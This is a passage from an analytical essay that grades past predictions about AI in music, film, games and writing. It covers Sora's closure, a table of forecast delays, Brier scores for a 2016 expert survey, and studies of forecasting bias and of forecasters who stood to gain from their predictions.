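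Russo's own example was far more demanding, because the viewer in it only has to ask. No service offers that in December 2026, and the wait is already about 1.8 times as long as he predicted. Landymore, in *Three Years Ago Today*, noted in April 2026 that nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas, and that AI was mostly being used behind the scenes. He also noted that Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies.

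Russo still supports the idea. In GamesRadar+'s *The Russo Brothers defend use of AI in The Electric State*, he argued that AI's tendency to make things up rules it out for surgery and driving but suits it to creative work. That argument has some merit for a single image or a line of dialogue. It is weaker for a feature film, because the heroine needs the same face, flat and motives in every scene, and a detail invented late in the film can undermine an earlier scene.

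### What became of Sora

OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers in December 2024 and launched a separate app for making and sharing clips in the autumn of 2025. People used the app to make videos of famous characters and actors, and OpenAI tightened the rules within days. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things, which stopped only after their estates and an actors' union protested.

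In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora for three years and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora*. In the press release, quoted in 404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood*, the two companies said they expected fans to start making videos with the characters in early 2026 and that Disney+ subscribers would be able to watch a selection, a forecast they were better placed than anyone to fulfil.

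On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, which also ended a deal with Disney that the two companies had not yet finalised. OpenAI had published a guide to using Sora safely only the day before, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*.

OpenAI's farewell message on X thanked users but gave no reason for closing Sora, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Sora, Ends Disney Deal*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the company was simplifying its product range. Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and to shift its priorities. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* said there were probably several reasons, and mentioned that the app had fallen steeply in the download charts after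 its initial success. None of these reports cited a lack of progress in the model as a reason. Sora could make good videos, but that was not enough to keep people using the app or to keep OpenAI funding it.

### Film effects, a praised short and two games

Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* made four predictions about film and games, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the grade for each.

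| Prediction | Made in | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | 2023 | Hit | Such effects appeared in Netflix and HBO productions |
| A game built around generative AI breaks out | 2024 | Miss | "Not yet" |
| A film or short made with significant use of AI wins major audience praise and causes a backlash | 2025 | Partial | *Thanksgiving Day* won a festival's public vote, then lost its cinema showing |
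| A game that AI generates in real time becomes the year's most-watched title on Twitch | 2025 | Miss | Five conventional games led the site |

The forecast counted as a hit was cautious, because Marvel had already used AI-generated images in the title sequence of its series *Secret Invasion* in June 2023, four months before the prediction. If "visual effects" means finished shots within the story, though, the forecast may have been marked correct too soon. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in July 2025, nine months after the deadline, that a collapsing building in *El Eternauta* was the first finished AI-generated footage in any of the company's own productions.

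*Thanksgiving Day*, an AI-made short, won the public vote at the Frame Forward festival, but the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after complaints. Only the predicted backlash therefore came true. The vote is weak evidence of "major audience praise" because the voters at a festival of AI films had chosen to watch AI films.

The technology for the games existed. In 2024 the start-up Decart released *Oasis*, a playable imitation of *Minecraft* with no conventional game program behind it. A model looks at the last few frames and the player's key presses and draws the next frame, many times a second. Early players found that the landscape could change when they turned away and back, because the model had only a short memory of what it had drawn. The Twitch prediction required a game of this kind to overtake *League of Legends*, *Counter-Strike* and *Grand Theft Auto V* within twelve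 months. Those games have spent a decade or more gathering players, and hardly any new game made by people overtakes them that quickly.

Since 2018 Benaich and his colleagues have graded 69 predictions on all subjects, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half. Their song prediction should count as a miss, which would lower the first figure to 46%. They also graded at least one other creative prediction generously. In 2022 they predicted that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers, and they marked it a hit because two companies each claimed more than a million users, who need not be developers. The hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions came without probabilities and a forecaster can raise the rate by choosing safer predictions.

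### Capability and audiences

In these fields, forecasts about what machines could do were more accurate than forecasts about what the public would choose. Alexander won his bet on the day it fell due, and AI effects reached professional productions roughly when Benaich expected. None of the forecasts that needed a large audience fully came true. The film prediction was half right, both game predictions were wrong, and Disney's fans never got their videos.

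The comparison is not quite fair. The audience forecasts were bolder and mostly had only a year to come true, while Alexander gave himself three. Forecasters also got capability badly wrong when they expected results soon, as the 90% on Metaculus and The Grid's delivery date show. And getting a picture from a machine in a minute is much easier than making a film that a million people want to see, with or without AI. Most films and games made by people don't draw an audience that size either, so many of the works that fell short of the audience forecasts would have done so even if people had made them.

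## Which errors recur

Most of the famous predictions about machines in the arts were wrong, though not all in the same way. The table compares sixteen of them. For predicted events that have not happened yet, the last column gives a minimum.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Stage claimed | Outcome by December 2026 | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics value a computer's music | 1967 | Acceptance | Failed | 4 if the 1997 Oregon concert counts, otherwise at least 6.9 |
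| Burck, 1964 | Computers mass-produce popular tunes | About 1984 | Deployment | Came true about 40 years late | About 3 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers cannot do tasks whose rules nobody can state | None | Never feasible | Wrong as worded | None |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Untrained people make music with composing software | 2009 | Demonstration, as a usable product | Came true about 2024 | 2.5 |
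| Kurzweil, 1999 | People take virtual artists seriously | 2019 | Acceptance | Right for music by 2026 | About 1.4 |
| British Telecom, early 2000s | A quarter of television celebrities are synthetic | About 2010 | Deployment | Failed | At least 2.6 |
| Hammond, 2011 | A program wins a Pulitzer Prize | 2016 | Acceptance | Failed | At least 3 |
| Hammond, 2011 | Computers write 90% of news | December 2026 | Deployment | Failed on the ordinary meaning of "news" | At least 1 |
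| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Creative jobs are among the last that computers can do | 2023 to 2033 | Feasibility | Order wrong; no whole job automated yet | None |
| The Grid, 2014 | Websites design themselves | 2015 | Demonstration, as a usable product | Roughly true by 2025 | About 10 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Even odds of a Top 40 song | 2026 | Feasibility | Probably met | About 1 or less |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Even odds of a bestseller | 2046 | Feasibility | Disputed | 0.35 if feasible now |
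| Khosla, 2019 | Software-made personal music replaces songs | 2029 | Deployment | Open | Too early |
| Alexander, 2022 | An image model draws three of five set scenes | June 2025 | Demonstration | Right | About 1 |
| Benaich, 2023 | An AI song reaches the US top ten or Spotify's Top Hits | October 2024 | Acceptance | Failed | At least 3 |
| Russo, 2023 | AI makes a film on request | 2025 | Demonstration | Failed, though people have assembled films from AI clips | At least 1.8 |

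Thirteen rows have a ratio. The median, using the lowest figure in each row, is 2.5, so the typical event in the table took at least two and a half times as long as its forecaster allowed.

That number comes from a hand-picked list. Adding all seventeen of Kurzweil's arts predictions for 2009 would make the forecasters in the table look much more accurate, because seven were right or mostly right. Larger samples of technology forecasts show no bias towards optimism. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins's review of long-term forecasts, done for the consultancy BryceTech, found the same. People may be unusually hopeful about machines in the arts, but it is more likely that they remember the hopeful forecasts because those are more fun to repeat.

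### The 2016 milestones after ten and a half years

Of the forecasters in the table, only the researchers in the 2016 survey gave several probabilities for each event, so their creative forecasts can have a Brier score. When Levermore scored them in early 2023, he counted none of the four creative tasks as achieved. Since then, the dates by which the researchers gave the essay and both songs a 50% chance of being achieved have passed.

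The survey gives probabilities only at certain years, so a score for December 2026 needs an estimate in between. The simplest way is a straight line. For the Top 40 song, the researchers gave 50% at ten years and 90% at twenty. At ten and a half years the line gives

50% + (10.5 − 10)/(20 − 10) × (90% − 50%) = 52%

The song in a given artist's style also comes out at 52%, the essay at 67.5% and the bestseller at 11%. If all four are now feasible, the Brier score is

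(0.48² + 0.48² + 0.325² + 0.89²)/4 = 0.34

which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If everything except the bestseller is feasible, the last term becomes 0.11² and the score falls to 0.14, which is very good.

The other half of the researchers, who gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, can be scored in the same way.

| Tasks that count as feasible | Score, researchers asked for years | Score, researchers asked for chances |
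|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| All but the bestseller | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| The essay and the song in an artist's style | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Only the essay | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For the researchers who gave years, the outcome for songs hardly changes their score, because a 52% forecast scores 0.23 if the event happens and 0.27 if it doesn't, where lower is better. The bestseller forecast scores either 0.79 or 0.01, so whether these researchers look worse than a coin flip or much better than one depends on the outcome for bestsellers.

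A laboratory could probably produce a story "good enough" for the *New York Times* list, judging by the blind tests of fine-tuned models and the Kindle book with substantial AI text that sold more than 80,000 copies. But people may have planned and edited that book heavily, and nobody has publicly shown that a machine can hold a large audience through a whole novel it wrote on its own. The lack of such a novel proves little, though, because the question was about feasibility. The same forecasts are therefore either poor or excellent, depending on how a judge interprets "good enough".

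How the survey asked the question affects the scores about as much as the bestseller does. When all four tasks count, the researchers who gave chances score 0.20 worse than those who gave years, because they gave the essay only about a 26% chance by now and the Top 40 song about 29%. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions and got even odds for the Top 40 song after 11.4 years, in late 2027, which is still in the future.

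Vague wording often makes old forecasts hard to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and reported that they were often too imprecise to judge. The 2016 survey was far more careful than most of those he examined.

### Early optimism

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the familiar history that the founders of AI promised too much and later forecasters learnt from their embarrassment. He found the original sources of many early predictions and read them in context. He concluded that some of the pioneers were over-optimistic, but that people often exaggerate how much.

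In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), one of the best-known accounts of past overoptimism about AI, quotes the sentence as an example of overconfidence. In the original passage, Simon went straight on to say that people would keep their advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service, and would therefore keep doing those jobs. He was still wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he was not predicting the end of human work.

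Muehlhauser's other example is a prediction that people repeat even though its source is doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

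A list that two professional futurists published in 1967 is better evidence of overconfidence. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, from the pervasive use of computers in business to human hibernation. Richard Albright later had eight experts independently rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and he counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. By that standard, about 45% were accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

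How confident had Kahn and Wiener been? They said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser worked it out from a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the two men would have bet on at even money, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Anything on the main list must have seemed likelier than that. Suppose they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true. Their Brier score would be

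0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

or nearly twice as bad as answering 50% throughout.

Accuracy varied a great deal by subject. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He wondered whether the steady fall in the price of computing had made that field easier to predict. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Kurzweil's predictions about the arts fit this pattern, as they were more accurate about tools than about software that creates.

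Later forecasters were also too optimistic. The Grid's ratio of 10 is the highest in the table. Forecasters whose predictions ran late, whether in the 1950s or the 2020s, had mostly set very short deadlines.

### Always twenty years away

Another common belief is that experts always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to attract money but far enough off that they won't soon be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median expert's answer in a survey. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded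 that experts did no better than anyone else and had probably used the same guesswork.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little sign of this pattern. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions has not held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data had no column separating the two groups. The paper had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both categories. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who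 had made them, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% from other AI researchers, 47% from futurists and 13% from everybody else. So the groups do differ, though the samples are small.

Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts he examined from the sample came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met online in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A habit of those futurists could easily be mistaken for a general human tendency.

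Forecasts about the arts do not cluster around twenty years ahead. Of the fourteen forecasts in the table that give a date for a particular event, ten are for dates no more than ten years ahead, and only Burck's and one of Kurzweil's are for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. One likely reason is that making a song or a film is a less ambitious goal than building a mind. Because the deadlines were short, many of these forecasters lived to see the result, which gave some of them a reason to regrade their forecasts.

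### Pessimism about original work

Sceptics have made a different error at least since 1949, when Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet from emotions it felt. They concluded that because people find something mysterious, such as originality or taste, no foreseeable program could manage it. Hofstadter made this error about beautiful music, and Frey and Osborne made it about what makes a picture good.

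Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus against this charge, arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading Dreyfus was right and impressively early, so the verdict on him also depends on how "digital computer" is interpreted.

The best measurements of recent pessimism about AI come from outside the arts. A 2022 forecasting tournament included 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions that had been settled by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical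 Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

The forecasters overestimated green technology in the same tournament, so they were not pessimistic in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also did no better individually than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

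Experts again underestimated the pace of AI progress in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a model from OpenAI reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, although the benchmark contained so few problems that one good run could change the score a lot.

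For most of the history of machine art, forecasters could not follow the trend rule because there was no measured trend. A researcher in 2016 could look up how quickly programs were improving at recognising photographs, but not at writing choruses. Forecasters who had only their intuition about creativity based their predictions on how hard the work is for people.

Pessimism about technology does not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed and found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of change and forecasts of no change. Assuming that little would happen gave forecasters in the 2022 tournament some protection from error, but that assumption was wrong on the AI questions.

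The arts have counter-examples too. In 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave a 90% chance that an image model would pass Alexander's test by the end of 2023, but none did. Forecasters had just watched machines start to draw well, and they were too optimistic about how soon machines would draw exactly what someone asked for.

### The wrong order

Frey and Osborne expected computers to master dishwashing well before graphic design. The researchers surveyed in 2016 made a milder version of the same mistake. According to Levermore's list, they gave machines even odds of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant within five and a half years, writing a school essay within seven and writing songs within ten. Students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT while Levermore was still marking laundry folding as not achieved.

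Mitchell traces errors like this to the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". People walk through a crowd or recognise a friend without effort, so they don't notice how much processing it takes. Chess and calculation feel difficult because people do them consciously, but they turned out to be easier to program. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point by comparing checkers with the skills of a one-year-old, and it explains the dishwasher example well.

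It explains the arts less well. In 2021, Mitchell included carrying on a conversation among her examples of things that are easy for people and hard for machines, and ChatGPT came out the next year. Although nearly everyone can hold a conversation and few people can do commercial illustration, both skills have an enormous supply of recorded examples to train on. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel while they wash a pan. A forecaster in 2013 who ranked jobs by the number of examples available would have done better than one who ranked them by how clever the work seemed.

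Simon predicted half a century before Frey and Osborne that people would keep doing rough manual work and face-to-face service. He got nearly every date wrong, but he predicted the order in which machines would take over work more accurately than their study, which applied a classifier to 702 occupations.

### From one example to a market

One recurring error is to treat an early success as evidence that a much harder one is near. Simon heard that one listener had found a computer's quartet interesting, and predicted that a computer would write acclaimed music within ten years. Hammond had software that could write up a baseball game, and predicted that software would win a Pulitzer. Mitchell calls this error the first-step fallacy, a name she takes from Dreyfus, who compared it to a man climbing a tree and claiming progress toward reaching the moon.

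Describing programs in human terms makes it easier to overestimate them. Mitchell cites a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers naming a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. Much of the vocabulary of machine art has the same problem. Kurzweil's "cybernetic musicians" of 2009 were programs that followed chords, and readers would have expected much less from "accompaniment software".

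How a working machine changes people's lives also depends on things that have little to do with the machine, such as whether somebody sells it, whether other people want it, and how much rivals, laws and habits get in the way. Wise found that the forecasters he studied were significantly less accurate about the effects of new technology than about the technology itself.

In the arts, too, forecasts of what a machine could do have generally been more accurate than forecasts of its deployment. All four deployment forecasts in the table have run late or are still open, while the two forecasts that were clearly on time, Alexander's and the survey's Top 40 song, were about capability. But the claims for The Grid and Kurzweil's composing software were also about capability, and both were years too early. Capabilities are easier to forecast than audiences only if the forecaster allows enough time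 for someone to invent the method.

Supply can also move faster than demand. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports on a study that counted AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks together and found that submitters had labelled about a third of them human-made. Rogelberg (2026), in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, describes thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. AI has been deployed in both trades if we count what people release, but not if we count what they play on Deezer. Burck correctly predicted in 1964 that computers would produce tunes, but did not address whether people would choose them.

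Forecasts of effects aren't always too high either. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025 in an AI Digest survey. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
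| Hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software faults repaired | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on tests with published scores, except in cybersecurity. They were less accurate about real-world effects. Although they were enthusiasts, they underestimated revenue by almost half, and they overestimated public concern about threefold. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data on these effects to extrapolate from. Anyone forecasting what audiences will like has the same problem.

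### Who moves the goalposts

In the history of machine art, forecasters have lowered the standard for their own predictions more often than sceptics have raised it. Newell, Shaw and Simon dropped the requirement of critics' approval from the music prediction within a year. Kurzweil counted a plastic guitar as evidence for four separate forecasts, Alexander accepted robots in place of people, and Benaich marked a prediction correct because of a song that had charted in the wrong country.

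Sceptics have changed their standards after the fact less often than their reputation suggests. Hofstadter said openly that a program had moved him and that this undermined his theory. Vitor and Marcus both agreed that Alexander had won in the end. Jefferson never had to change his standard, because no test could show whether a machine had met it. When a rule did change after the event, an industry body changed it to protect a business, as in Australia, and the change moved the target for optimists and sceptics alike.

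Self-grading also inflates scores in the wider record. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, compares Kurzweil's claim that 78% of his predictions were entirely correct with the blogger's estimate of about 67% for himself and his colleagues. Independent judges on Albright's panel rated fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as correct, a result the blogger found sobering. The forecasts were different, so self-grading may not explain the whole gap. Luu found that poor predictors tended to pick out a few hits, or statements that sounded like hits, and use them to sell their next predictions without seriously studying their misses.

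Independent judges only partly solve the problem. Albright's eight judges differed greatly over how many of the 100 innovations had happened, and they disagreed most over vague entries such as new techniques for keeping fit.

### Forecasters with something to sell

Kurzweil, British Telecom, Hammond, The Grid, Khosla, Benaich and Russo all stood to gain money or publicity if people believed in creative machines. They made nine of the sixteen predictions in the table, and none of the nine has come true on time. People with less at stake also did badly. Burck, a journalist, was eventually right, but his prediction took three times as long to come true as he had expected. Dreyfus and the two Oxford academics, who had no product to promote, were too sceptical.

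A stake in a technology can also bring knowledge of it, as it did when Kurzweil, who sold synthesizers, correctly forecast their spread. The careers of the machine-learning researchers who made forecasts in 2016 depended on progress in their field, yet if anything they were too cautious about when a machine would write a bestseller.

The sample is too small to separate these influences. The sixteen rows come from thirteen forecasters, several outcomes are still open, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities cannot be fully judged until 2033. Seven of the nine predictions from people with something to sell were also due within ten years, so we can't tell from this record whether those predictions missed their deadlines because of commercial interest or because the deadlines were short.
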